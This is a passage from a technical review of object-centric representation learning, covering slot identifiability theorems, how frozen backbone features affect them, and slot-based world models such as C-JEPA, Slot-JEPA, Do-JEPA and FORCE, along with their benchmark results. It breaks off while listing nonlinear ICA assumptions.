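$$C_{\text{comp}} = \sum_{n} \sum_{k<j} \Big\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \Big\rVert \, \Big\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \Big\rVert .$$

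For the four-pixel image, the contrast is 0 with the true numbers and 7.5 with the rotated ones.

The slot identifiability score (SIS) measures how well learned slots recover the true ones. Each learned slot is matched to a true slot, and a small model is trained to predict the true slot from the learned one, which gives an $R^2$. The score subtracts the highest $R^2$ with which the same learned slot predicts any other object. A slot that predicts the red ball with an $R^2$ of 0.95 and the blue ball with 0.30 therefore scores 0.65. Segmentation scores don't penalize a slot for encoding information about other objects.

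The researchers trained 180 models on artificial data with two, three or five slots. Those with both low reconstruction error and low contrast had high SIS values, as the theorem predicts. The researchers also trained three kinds of object-centric model, including slot attention, on simulated images of two to four coloured shapes. SIS tended to rise as error and contrast fell, but the slots could also predict properties of objects that they weren't matched with. Each slot had 16 numbers for an object with five properties, and the models seem to have used the extra numbers for information that their decoders ignored. A slot can therefore produce a clean mask for one object while also containing information about others. All these models learned from raw data or pixels, without a pretrained backbone.

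### Objects that share pixels

Reflections, translucent objects and the edges where one object covers another all break compositionality, because several objects affect the same pixel. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, relax the condition. Their decoders allow any number of objects to affect a pixel, provided the contributions add up:

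$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f^{(k)}(z_k).$$

In return, the contributions have to be sufficiently nonlinear. The linear four-pixel image above fails this test, because its rotated decoder is also a sum. One of the paper's own examples, again with two objects and four pixels, passes:

$$f(z) = \big(z_1,\ z_1^2,\ z_1^3,\ z_1^4\big) + \big(w,\ w^2,\ w^3,\ w^4\big), \qquad w = z_2 + 1,$$

with $z_1$ between $-1$ and 0 and $z_2$ between 0 and 1. Every pixel depends on both objects, yet both are recoverable. To see why, write the true numbers as functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the learned ones. An additive decoder has no cross derivative between $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, so

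$$\sum_{k=1}^{2} \Big( f^{(k)\prime\prime}\, \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \hat z_1} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \hat z_2} + f^{(k)\prime}\, \frac{\partial^2 v_k}{\partial \hat z_1 \partial \hat z_2} \Big) = 0 .$$

Each $f^{(k)\prime}$ and $f^{(k)\prime\prime}$ is a list of four numbers, one per pixel. Sufficient nonlinearity means these four lists are linearly independent. Here the matrix they form has determinant $24(w - z_1)^4$, which is never zero because $w$ is at least 1 and $z_1$ is at most 0. Every coefficient in the equation must then be zero, including the product $\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \hat z_1} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \hat z_2}$. So near any scene, each true number depends on only one learned number. Lachapelle and colleagues extend this to all scenes by assuming that the training scenes form one connected set and that each object's contribution determines its properties.

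They tested the theorem on 64 by 64 pixel images of two balls. Their latent matching score measures how well each learned block predicts its matching true block, where 100 is perfect. When the balls moved independently in two dimensions, the additive decoder scored 92.2 and an unrestricted one 53.9. Both reconstructed the images almost perfectly, so low reconstruction error was weak evidence that the learned blocks matched the true ones. In another test, the balls moved only up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half. On images with both balls in the upper half, the additive decoder scored 89.5 and the unrestricted one 73.7.

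The researchers removed all images in which one ball hid part of the other, because additive decoders can't represent them. The theorem also excludes scenes with two indistinguishable objects.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) puts both theorems into one framework. Its principle is that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, moving only the front half of a car destroys the car, but moving the whole car leaves the street intact. The paper measures complexity by order of derivative. Objects with no interaction never affect the same pixel (compositionality). Objects with first-order interaction can affect the same pixel, but their cross derivatives are zero (additivity). Second-order interaction also allows products, such as one ball's brightness times another's shininess, which is a simple model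 of a reflection.

If objects interact at most at order $n$, and no object can be split into parts that also interact only at order $n$, the slots are recoverable under some further technical conditions. The paper proves this for $n = 0$, 1 and 2. It also proves that a model that has recovered the slots will handle new combinations of familiar objects if the interaction limit also holds for those combinations. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) earlier derived a similar guarantee from compositional decoders.

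Enforcing these conditions exactly takes too much computation for images, so the 2024 paper approximates them with two penalties on a transformer. One penalizes pixels that depend on several slots, and the other penalizes slots that store more information than necessary. The researchers tested the model on Sprites, which has two to four flat shapes per image, and CLEVR6, which has up to six simulated 3D objects that cast shadows and reflections. The Jacobian interaction score (JIS) in the table is 100 when every pixel depends on only one slot.

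| Model | Sprites, JIS | CLEVR6, JIS |
|---|---|---|
| Slot attention, separate decoding of each slot | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| Slot attention, transformer decoder | 73.6 | 63.1 |
| Transformer, no penalties | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, interaction penalty only | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, capacity penalty only | 92.8 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, both penalties | 95.0 | 83.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from limiting capacity, which fits the role of slot size in the original proof. But a high JIS isn't always a good sign. On CLEVR6, the model that decoded each slot separately had the highest JIS but failed to draw the reflections. JIS also measures only what the decoder uses, so unlike SIS, it can't detect information in a slot about other objects if the decoder ignores it. These models also learned from pixels.

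### Assumptions about the slots themselves

*Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) assumes that slots collected over the whole dataset follow a mixture distribution, made of several overlapping clusters. Unlike the single Gaussian in the first section, a mixture generally changes when rotated. Kori and colleagues prove that their assumption makes the slots identifiable without labels, up to a class of transformations that they treat as equivalent. They report experiments on simple two-dimensional data and high-resolution images.

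*Interaction Asymmetry* points out that no assumption about the distribution of scenes can determine what the decoder does with combinations that never occur, because a distribution describes only the scenes that do occur. Guaranteeing correct behaviour on new combinations also requires restricting the decoder.

### Patch features that mix objects

The decoder theorems don't require $x$ to be a list of pixels. If slots reconstruct DINOv2 features, the generator consists of rendering the scene and then applying the backbone, and the theorems' conditions must hold for the two steps combined. None of the three decoder papers proves or tests this. The way transformers work suggests that the conditions fail, at least in their exact form.

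In a transformer, self-attention replaces each patch's vector with a blend that includes information from the other patches. Take the four-pixel image again, and treat each pixel as a patch. Suppose each patch keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% from a patch on the other ball:

$$h = \big(0.9z_1 + 0.1z_2,\ \ 1.8z_1 + 0.3z_2,\ \ 0.1z_1 + 0.9z_2,\ \ 0.2z_1 + 2.7z_2\big).$$

Every feature now depends on both balls. Renaming the variables can't undo this, because the four features combine $z_1$ and $z_2$ in four different proportions, and a compositional decoder with two slots can produce only two of those proportions. A two-slot decoder would therefore either leave some reconstruction error or not be compositional.

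With fixed proportions, the features are at least additive, but real attention computes its proportions from the patches. If patch 1 takes a proportion $a(z_1, z_2)$ of its new value from patch 3, that value is $(1-a)z_1 + a z_2$, whose cross derivative is generally not zero. Allowing second-order interactions wouldn't generally help either, because the proportions come from a softmax, which isn't a polynomial.

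The backbone may also discard information. The theorems require that $x$ determine every property of every object. *Oh-A-Dino* found DINO features unreliable on colour, and if two shades give the same features, no slot computed from them can distinguish the shades. A backbone that kept all the information could still violate the conditions by mixing objects in its features. Lachapelle and colleagues show that their result still holds after a known invertible transformation of the image, because one can undo the transformation before training. For a backbone, that would mean turning the features back into pixels, which removes the reason for using features.

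The slot models themselves also don't meet the theorems' assumptions. Their slots have far more dimensions than a handful of object properties would need. DINOSAUR's simpler decoder isn't additive, because its softmax masks make each slot's contribution depend on all the others. Its transformer decoder doesn't limit how the slots interact.

This removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that slots trained on features fail. Attention may mix information mostly between patches of the same object, in which case the conditions would nearly hold. The SIS experiments on simulated shapes suggest that recovery declines gradually as the contrast rises, although the theorems don't give a rate. Researchers could measure the problem directly in a simulator by changing only the blue ball, recording how much the frozen features on the red ball's patches change, and then computing SIS for slots trained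 on those features.

Slots learned from pretrained features may not match the objects in a scene. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes its slots as components that aren't guaranteed to match physical objects. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) trains slots on frozen DINOv2 features for robot tasks and reports that small cubes often merge with the robot or the background because they cover few patches.

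The theorems also assume that the model has exactly as many slots as the scene has objects. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) found that the splitting and merging described earlier occur across several methods and datasets when this number is wrong, especially during training. In *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations*, Madan, Pujol Vidal and colleagues (2026) ran trained slot models on frozen DINOv2 features with 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 slots, without retraining them, which let them match finer regions to the coarser regions that best contained them. Irreducibility gives a definite criterion for what counts as one object, but what these models treat as one object depends partly on how many slots the user chooses.

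### The right object and readable numbers

Even a slot that provably matches the red ball may be uninterpretable, because blockwise recovery allows the ball's properties to mix within the slot. Suppose the ball's true properties are its horizontal position $p$ and vertical position $q$. A slot that stores $p + q$ and $p - q$ meets the guarantee as well as one that stores $p$ and $q$, but raising only its first number would move the ball diagonally rather than sideways.

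Making the blocks smaller doesn't easily solve this. If every block has one number, the additive theorem recovers each number separately, but only if every property makes its own separate contribution to the image. Two balls contribute separately when neither hides the other, but a ball's horizontal and vertical positions don't, because together they determine which pixels the ball covers. Interaction asymmetry relies on this kind of entanglement to group an object's properties in one slot, so separating the properties inside a slot requires another assumption or labels.

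A slot may also lack a property. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) says that decoders that process slots without other information about the image force each slot to store its object's absolute position. The paper also describes slots that don't vary with position, and uses this invariance to simplify video models. Such a slot may follow the right object, but if position is one of the true properties, it fails the definition of slot identifiability because the position can't be computed from the slot.

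Some methods build the separation into the slot instead. *Learning Global Object-Centric Representations via Disentangled Slot Attention* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides each slot, computed from frozen DINO features, into two parts. The first holds position, size and orientation. The second holds appearance and shape, which the model selects from a learned list of prototypes shared by all scenes. Limiting the second part to a prototype makes it hard to store an object's exact position there. The first part has no such limit, so it could still hold some information about appearance, and its individual numbers aren't labeled with the properties they represent.

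## Predicting and editing object interactions on top of slots

Slots for the red ball, the blue ball and the background describe the scene at a single moment. A structural causal model would also need functions that compute each ball's next state from the current state of both. Those functions would have to account for the spring, which has no slot. Researchers therefore train a second network on top of a slot encoder to predict how the slots change. The result is a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, usually given a robot's actions.

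Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the functions are right. Suppose that in every training video the two balls drift along together, exactly one rest length apart. The spring then exerts no force, so a model with a spring and one without predict every video equally well. Their predictions differ only when someone stops the red ball, which slows the blue ball in the first model but not in the second. More generally, *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026), a conceptual preprint, states the standard causal inference result that learning to predict observed events doesn't determine what would happen under other actions, unless the data include interventions or the model adds assumptions.

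A model can also include interactions without giving a person any way to change them. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use slots from a frozen encoder, such as DINOSAUR, and update each one by

$$s^i_{t+1} = \mathrm{node}\Big(s^i_t,\ a^i_t,\ \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{edge}(s^i_t, s^j_t, a_t)\Big),$$

where $a$ is the robot's action and the edge network computes a message for each pair of slots. On two simulated robot tasks, their system learned about as well as EfficientZeroV2, a similar planner without objects. But the edge network computes its messages afresh at every step. Deleting the message between the two balls would remove their interaction for one step, after which it would return.

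### Hiding an object's past

A moving ball usually continues much as before, so a model can predict most frames well by extrapolating each object's own motion and ignoring the other objects. To prevent this shortcut, *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-JEPA, a model trained with the past of some objects hidden. C-JEPA is built on frozen slots, mainly from VideoSAUR. Like other joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), it predicts representations instead of pixels.

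For each training clip, the method chooses a set $\mathcal{M}$ of objects and removes their slots from every past frame except the earliest, $t_0$. In place of the slot for object $i$ at time $\tau$, it inserts

$$\tilde z^i_\tau = \phi(z^i_{t_0}) + e_\tau .$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned linear map and $e_\tau$ is a learned vector that marks the time. The first term is the identity anchor. Slots have no fixed order, so without the anchor a transformer couldn't identify which object is missing.

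The method hides all the slots after the current time $t$ as well, and a transformer predicts everything hidden at once. Training minimizes the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}}\ \sum_{t_0 < \tau \le t} \lVert \hat z^i_\tau - z^i_\tau \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{i}\sum_{\tau > t} \lVert \hat z^i_\tau - z^i_\tau \rVert^2\Big].$$

The first sum covers the hidden past and the second covers the future. If the red ball's past is missing, the blue ball's motion is the best remaining evidence of it, so the model must learn something about the spring to lower the first sum. At test time, the model receives the whole past.

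Nam and colleagues prove that a model can predict a hidden object with the lowest possible error only if it uses the object's "influence neighbourhood", the smallest set of other variables that contains all the available information about the object. This result follows almost directly from the definition, and the neighbourhood need not be causal. If someone tilts the table, both balls roll the same way, and the blue ball's path helps to predict the red ball's even if no spring connects them. The researchers say that "causal" in their title refers to predictive dependencies from past to future that remain stable under masking, and they don't claim causal identifiability. They also didn't compare the neighbourhoods with known causal graphs.

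They tested the model on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without a certain object. The world model extended each video from 128 to 160 frames, and a separate network learned to answer questions from the resulting slots. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly for two slot encoders.

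| Objects masked | VideoSAUR, all questions | VideoSAUR, counterfactual | SAVi, all questions | SAVi, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 77.3 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 84.0 | 49.7 | 78.4 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 50.3 | 83.9 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 79.0 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 89.4 | 68.8 | 73.3 | 34.1 |

With VideoSAUR slots, masking four of the seven raised counterfactual accuracy by 21 points. The best number to mask depends heavily on the encoder, though. With SAVi slots, masking two worked best, and masking four made the model worse than masking none.

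These scores are indirect evidence about counterfactuals, because no experiment removed an object from the world model and reran it. The question-answering network learned to answer counterfactual questions from predictions of what would actually happen. The gain therefore shows that masking made the slots more informative about interactions, but not that editing C-JEPA would produce the right alternative future.

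### Planning with about 1% of the numbers

A robot can use a world model to choose its actions. It simulates many action sequences, compares each predicted final state with the goal, carries out the start of the best sequence, then plans again. C-JEPA searches by sampling, repeatedly drawing new sequences close to the best ones so far. *Slot-MPC* (2026) instead uses gradients to adjust the actions until the predicted slots match those of a goal image.

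Nam and colleagues used Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Their main comparison was DINO-WM, a world model that predicts all DINOv2 patch features. All models in the table start from frozen DINOv2 features.

| Model | Input numbers per frame | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, dense patches | 75,264 | 91.3 |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 768 | 60.7 |
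| Slots with C-JEPA's predictor, no masking | 768 | 76.0 |
| C-JEPA, one object masked | 768 | 88.7 |

C-JEPA came within 2.7 points of DINO-WM with 1.02% of the input. It planned for 50 test cases in 673 seconds on one graphics processor, 8.6 times as fast as DINO-WM, which took 5,763 seconds. Most of the planning time goes into running the predictor on candidate action sequences, so reducing its input makes planning much faster. However, replacing the patches with slots and changing nothing else lowered the score by more than 30 points.

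In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for C-JEPA's success on this task. They noticed that C-JEPA's VideoSAUR slots split objects apart and mixed them with the background. When they replaced VideoSAUR with a newer slot model, SlotContrast, and DINOv2 with DINOv3, the world model succeeded 84.7% of the time without any masking. The full C-JEPA recipe with VideoSAUR reached 85.3% in their tests, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

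Their experiments also raise doubts about what masking teaches the model. C-JEPA receives proprioception, the robot's own reading of its position, as an extra input. With VideoSAUR slots and proprioception, masking raised the success rate from 73.3% to 85.3%. Without proprioception, masking lowered success for both encoders, and more masking lowered it further. The researchers suspect that when the robot's slot is masked, the model can predict much of it from the position reading, so it doesn't need to learn how the robot and the block interact. This challenges only the Push-T result, because they didn't repeat the CLEVRER test, where the gains from masking were largest.

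As SlotContrast trained, planning success rose with segmentation quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO. These correlations compare checkpoints from different stages of training, so other properties of the slots may have improved at the same time. The gains in planning success levelled off once the slots separated the objects well, and they levelled off early on a second simulated task, which involved a cube.

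Slots added little robustness. When the objects changed appearance, SlotContrast's world model did best, but DINO-WM's performance dropped only moderately. The performance of LeWM, which was trained from scratch on pixels, dropped sharply, so most of the robustness seems to come from the pretrained features. Every model failed when an object changed shape, which alters how it moves when pushed.

### Fixed slots and moving masks

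*Slot-JEPA* freezes the slots more thoroughly. Pretraining begins with V-JEPA 2.1, a video backbone, and adjusts it together with a slot module on ordinary videos. Both then stay frozen for all later tasks. Within one planning task the slots themselves remain constant and only their masks change, so that the feature of patch $n$ at time $t$ is approximately

$$z_{t,n} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{t,k,n}\, s_k ,$$

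where $m_{t,k,n}$ is slot $k$'s share of the patch. For $T$ frames with $N$ patches of $D$ numbers each, the dense features contain $TND$ numbers, while the slots and masks contain $KD + TKN$. With 16 slots, that is about 2.5% as many.

To find out what this preserves, the researchers tested the frozen features on seven benchmarks of real photographs and videos. Scores rose on six compared with the original V-JEPA 2.1, including segmentation on VOC, which went from 72.1 to 75.1. The exception was depth estimation on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, which fell from 89.2 to 87.8. These scores show that adding the slot module didn't spoil the backbone for other uses. But the backbone also changed during pretraining, and the paper's conclusion describes the tested features as mixtures of encoder features and slot reconstructions, so the scores are weaker evidence that 2.5% of the numbers could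 replace the rest.

The fixed slots also allow a better way to measure progress towards a goal. If an object covers one patch, its current and goal masks differ at two positions whether the goal is three patches away or nine, so a patch-by-patch comparison gives the same result for both. *Slot-JEPA* uses optimal transport, which measures how far the mask has to move across the image. With squared distance, the results are 9 and 81. The version in the paper also allows a mask to grow or shrink for a penalty, since objects can be partly hidden.

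*Slot-JEPA* succeeded in 93 of 108 simulated robot-arm cases, while V-JEPA 2.1 with its own predictor succeeded in 38, even though this dense-feature model received the true target position until the arm was within 30 centimetres of it. Part of the difference comes from *Slot-JEPA*'s new predictor, which looks up relevant earlier movements. Using this predictor with the dense features raised the number of successes from 38 to 63.

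On Push-T, *Slot-JEPA* succeeded in 92% of cases, compared with 74% for DINO-WM, or 88% when DINO-WM also received the goal in numerical form. These figures aren't comparable with Nam and colleagues' results, where DINO-WM reached 91.3%, because the test set-ups differ. When the pushed object's shape was changed, *Slot-JEPA*'s success rate fell to 58%, compared with 28% for DINO-WM.

A person can display the predicted masks to see where the model predicts each region will go. The experiments measure planning but don't test whether editing a slot or a mask changes the prediction correctly.

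### Two futures from the same moment

Masking changes what a model sees, but the training videos still show only what happened. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, change what happens. They save the complete state of a simulator, including its random numbers, and start two runs from it. One run begins with an action $a$, and the other begins with a reference action $a_\varnothing$, which usually means doing nothing. The difference between the two futures is the effect of the action:

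$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing} .$$

The model also predicts both futures, and an effect loss penalizes the squared difference between its predicted effect $\widehat{\Delta z}$ and the true one.

A loss on the effect penalizes different errors than separate losses on the two predictions. Suppose a model places a block 1 cm too far to the right both with and without a push. The squared errors total 2 cm², but the predicted effect of the push is right. If the model instead places the block 1 cm too far right with the push and 1 cm too far left without it, the squared errors again total 2 cm², but the predicted effect is off by 2 cm. Only the effect loss distinguishes these cases. It also doesn't penalize errors that both futures share, which may be why it can make ordinary predictions worse.

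On frozen VideoSAUR slots from simulated Push-T, this training beat C-JEPA-style masking on all six of the researchers' measures. Its error was 30% lower on ordinary predictions and 12% lower on the predicted effects of actions that moved the block. Masking was no better than chance at predicting which slots would respond. Part of the advantage may come from seeing a second future for each state, which logged videos don't provide.

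The fairest test trains a control model on the same pairs of futures, but as separate, ordinary examples that are never compared. Resani and Shi ran it on models that represent the whole scene as a single vector, so the results don't depend on slots. After fine-tuning on Push-T, the effect loss reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4%. On new cases with more typical actions, the reduction was 11.2%, but the predicted displacement of the block was 3% less accurate when the block moved. Training on natural action sequences corrected this and made the displacement error 13.5% lower than the control's.

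In a second simulator, where a robot finger pushes a block, the effect loss reduced errors in predicted effects by about 20% when mass and friction changed. But training from scratch this way made ordinary predictions 51% to 53% less accurate. Fine-tuning an existing model avoided nearly all of that drop in accuracy and kept a 13% improvement in predicted effects under changed physics. Adding paired training to an existing planner left its success rate within 3 points of the original, so better predictions of effects didn't clearly improve planning.

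A part of a model that is easy to read can still mislead. In one experiment, on an artificial system with four objects and three irrelevant variables, the model had an explicit mask meant to show which variable the action affects first. A penalty made the mask pick exactly one variable, but it picked an irrelevant one in every test case. Adding the effect loss didn't help, because later layers could still pass the effect on to the right objects. Training the mask on which object responded first in the paired futures made it right in 99.95% of cases. The order of the later responses also revealed the links between the four objects, if the frames were close enough together in time.

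The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. Two real pushes never start from identical conditions, so the difference between them also contains noise. Resani and Shi don't claim to identify the underlying mechanisms.

### A spring that can be edited

*FORCE* (Sood and Lee, 2026) tests inspectability directly by changing an interaction inside the model and checking how its predictions change. In the simulated world, four objects move in a box, and springs connect two of the pairs. Slot attention on frozen DINOv2 features finds the objects, and the centre of each slot's attention map gives the object's position. Optical flow, which estimates motion between frames, gives its velocity.

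For each pair of objects, a small network looks at 16 frames of their distance and of how fast they approach or separate. It summarizes these in eight numbers, which stay fixed for the rest of the prediction. A linear layer turns them into two coefficients, $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ij}$, and the force between the objects is

$$f_{ij} = \big(\alpha_{ij}\, d_{ij} - \beta_{ij}\big)\, \hat u_{ij},$$

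where $d_{ij}$ is their distance and $\hat u_{ij}$ points from one to the other. A spring with stiffness $k$ and rest length $L$ pulls with force $k(d - L)$, so $\alpha$ corresponds to $k$ and $\beta / \alpha$ to $L$.

Suppose the model infers $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 4.1$ for one pair, which implies a rest length of 0.41. For a second, donor pair it infers $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 3.15$, a rest length of 0.35. The four possible edits work as follows when the objects are 0.5 apart:

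| Edit | New $\alpha$ | New $\beta$ | Rest length | Force at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Remove the spring | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Change its rest length by 0.05 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Transfer the donor's rest length | 10 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| Introduce a copy of the donor's spring to an unconnected pair | 9 | 3.15 | 0.35 | 1.35 |

The 2020 video model of Li, Torralba and colleagues also held its inferred interactions fixed. But to edit them, users needed a mapping to the simulator's parameters that had been fitted to true values. FORCE edits use only numbers the model produced or constants the user chose.

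Holding the eight numbers fixed makes the edits last. When Sood and Lee recomputed them at every step, the model gradually restored the original interaction. After 10 steps, the score for removing a spring had fallen by 80%, and the scores for the other edits had fallen by 13% to 29%. After 21 steps, removing a spring no longer had any effect.

### Scoring the change, not the outcome

Comparing a model's edited prediction with the simulator's result after the same edit can give a better score to a model that ignores the edit. Suppose a ball ends up at position 5.0, and removing the spring changes this to 5.2. A model predicts 6.0 without the edit and 6.2 with it. It predicts the edit's effect of 0.2 correctly, but its edited prediction is off by 1.0. A model that ignored the edit and still predicted 6.0 would be off by only 0.8. This is a practical problem for FORCE, because its ordinary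 prediction error is 1.5 to 11 times as large as the true effect of an edit.

Sood and Lee therefore compare the two changes:

$$\Delta \hat y = \hat y_{\text{edit}} - \hat y_{\text{no edit}}, \qquad \Delta y^* = y^*_{\text{edit}} - y^*_{\text{no edit}} .$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's prediction for an object's position after 10 steps and $y^*$ is the simulator's result. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, averaged over all objects that the edit actually moves. A score of 1 means every object changes course in the right direction, while unrelated directions would average 0. An object also counts as 0 if the model predicts no change for it.

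The table gives the scores from video and from exact positions. It also includes two controls. One uses no model and simply pushes the objects in the direction the edit would plausibly move them, and the other edits the wrong pair. The controls used the development clips, so the table also gives FORCE's score on those clips.

| Edit | Video, held-out clips | Video, development clips | Plausible direction only | Wrong pair | Exact positions |
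|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 0.19 | 0.20 | -0.02 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Change | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | -0.05 | 0.63 |
| Transfer | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Introduce | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 | -0.03 | 0.85 |

A cosine of 0.37 corresponds to an error of 68 degrees, and 0.85 to an error of 32 degrees. With video as input, the edits have a real effect in roughly the right direction, but a person couldn't rely on the predicted path. The highest score from video is the least impressive, since most of it can be achieved without a model. The scores from exact positions come from a single training run.

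The score ignores the size of a change, so a model would still get a perfect score if it moved every ball in the right direction but only a tenth as far as it should. To predict an edit's effect correctly, a model would have to get both the direction and the size right.

The results from exact positions also benefit from built-in physics. FORCE moves objects with the simulator's own update rule, including its speed limit and wall bounces, and calculates forces with a spring formula. The model only has to learn which pairs of objects are connected and how strongly. The spring formula isn't essential, since a learned force function did better on exact positions, although it trained less reliably. Sood and Lee didn't report replacing the update rule.

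FORCE also has no special ability to discover which objects are connected by springs. A simple rule based on each pair's average distance did slightly better, because a spring keeps its objects near a characteristic distance. The researchers therefore don't claim that FORCE discovers relations from video.

### The precision that edits need

The large gap between video and exact positions comes mainly from perception. Sood and Lee trained the model on true positions with increasing amounts of random noise, in images 224 pixels wide. The edits worked well up to about 1 pixel of noise and then got rapidly worse. At about 1.7 pixels, the model's ordinary predictions became no better than assuming the objects don't interact. The slots locate objects with an average error of 3.8 pixels. That is small compared with the objects (about 36 pixels wide) and the backbone's patches (14 pixels wide), so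 a mask can look nearly perfect and still be too imprecise for predicting and editing interactions.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, since edits from video still work to some extent at 3.8 pixels. The added noise was random, whereas a slot's error may be similar from one frame to the next. If a slot always places a ball 3 pixels too far left, for example, that error doesn't affect its estimate of the ball's speed.

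Of the corrections tested, supplying the true starting velocities helped most. For the edit that removes a spring, telling the model which pairs were connected raised the score from 0.20 to 0.25, and adding the true velocities raised it to 0.38. Adding the true starting positions as well gave 0.35, so errors in those positions did no further harm. Velocity is hard to measure because it is calculated from small differences between positions. The model's estimates were off by 65% of the true speed, and none of the alternatives tested was clearly better. Even with all these corrections, the score stayed well below the 0.63 from exact positions. Errors in the spring coefficients, which the model infers from the same imprecise video, probably explain much of the remaining gap.

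Slot attention also limited which scenes the researchers could use. It didn't assign each object its own slot when the objects were discs that differed only in colour, so the researchers gave every object a distinct shape. This system would therefore have had difficulty separating a red ball and a blue ball of the same size, even before dealing with the spring.

A user can judge roughly when to trust the model from the size of an edit's true effect. For removing a spring, the score was 0.42 in the 20% of cases where the edit had the largest effect, and -0.06, slightly worse than a random direction, in the 20% where it had the smallest. The method cannot handle collisions, because they depend on the moment of contact and leave no lasting connection that the model could store and a person could edit.

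## Recovering causal variables from frozen representations

FORCE uses fixed rules to compute each object's position and velocity from slot masks, and small errors in those values spoil its edits. Researchers can instead learn causal variables by training a small map on a backbone's frozen features, hoping that each output will match one true variable.

The slot theorems restrict how objects combine into an image, and a backbone that mixes information between patches violates that restriction. Theorems from nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) instead restrict how the latent variables behave. They place few restrictions on the function that maps these variables to the data, so they can still hold when that function includes a backbone.

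### Why the backbone can drop out of the proof

Let $s_t$ be the true state at time $t$, such as the positions and velocities of the red and blue balls. A nonlinear ICA theorem assumes that the observations are $x_t = g(s_t)$, where $g$ is unknown but smooth and injective. Injective means that two different states never produce the same observation, so the observation determines the state.

The theorem requires $g$ only to be smooth and injective. Drawing a picture of the balls is one such function. If drawing the picture and then running it through a backbone is also smooth and injective, the theorem's conclusion still holds when the backbone's features replace the pixels.

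Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, apply this argument to diffusion models. The small trained map $h$ turns the frozen features into $z_t = h(x_t)$, and under the theorem's assumptions the recovery is coordinatewise. The proof is only a few lines long because it relies on older ICA theorems. The theorem doesn't guarantee that contrastive training on frozen features will always succeed. If the assumptions hold only approximately, the map may recover mixtures or blocks of variables instead.

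### What an auxiliary variable adds

In the first section, rotating the positions of two independently placed balls by 45 degrees gave new variables that fitted the pictures equally well. Now suppose the pictures come from two known conditions. In condition 1, the positions $z_1$ (red) and $z_2$ (blue) both have variance 1. In condition 2, someone places the red ball less carefully, so $z_1$ has variance 4. The covariance of the rotated variables is $(\mathrm{Var}(z_2) - \mathrm{Var}(z_1))/2$, which is 0 in condition 1 and $-1.5$ in condition 2. The true positions are independent in both conditions, but the rotated ones are independent only in condition 1. A method that requires independence within every condition can therefore reject the rotation.

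The condition label is an auxiliary variable, usually written $u$. Time, a robot's commands or an experimental setting can also serve as $u$. An auxiliary variable helps only if it affects the variables differently from one another. If condition 2 raised both variances to 4, the rotated variables would stay independent and the label would be useless.

Contrastive training can exploit such a label without anyone measuring the positions. Suppose a network learns to tell which condition a picture came from. Its best possible score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

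$$\log \frac{p(z_1, z_2 \mid \text{condition 2})}{p(z_1, z_2 \mid \text{condition 1})} = \tfrac{3}{8} z_1^2 - \log 2 .$$

To compute this score, the network has to extract the red ball's position from the picture and ignore the blue ball's. The score depends only on the square of $z_1$, so the sign of $z_1$ stays unknown in this example. Theorems differ in how much ambiguity they leave, and some require a further unmixing step after training.

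Time-contrastive learning (TCL) trains a network to tell which stretch of a recording a sample came from. Generalized contrastive learning (GCL) trains it to distinguish true pairs of observation and auxiliary value from shuffled pairs. For a system that changes over time, Sandilya and colleagues list five assumptions:

1. The features are a smooth, injective function of the state.
2. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and $u$. For the balls, the state must therefore include velocities as well as positions.
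3. Given the current state and $u$, each variable's next value varies independently of the others. A rigid rod between the balls would violate this, because it forces both positions to change together within a single step.
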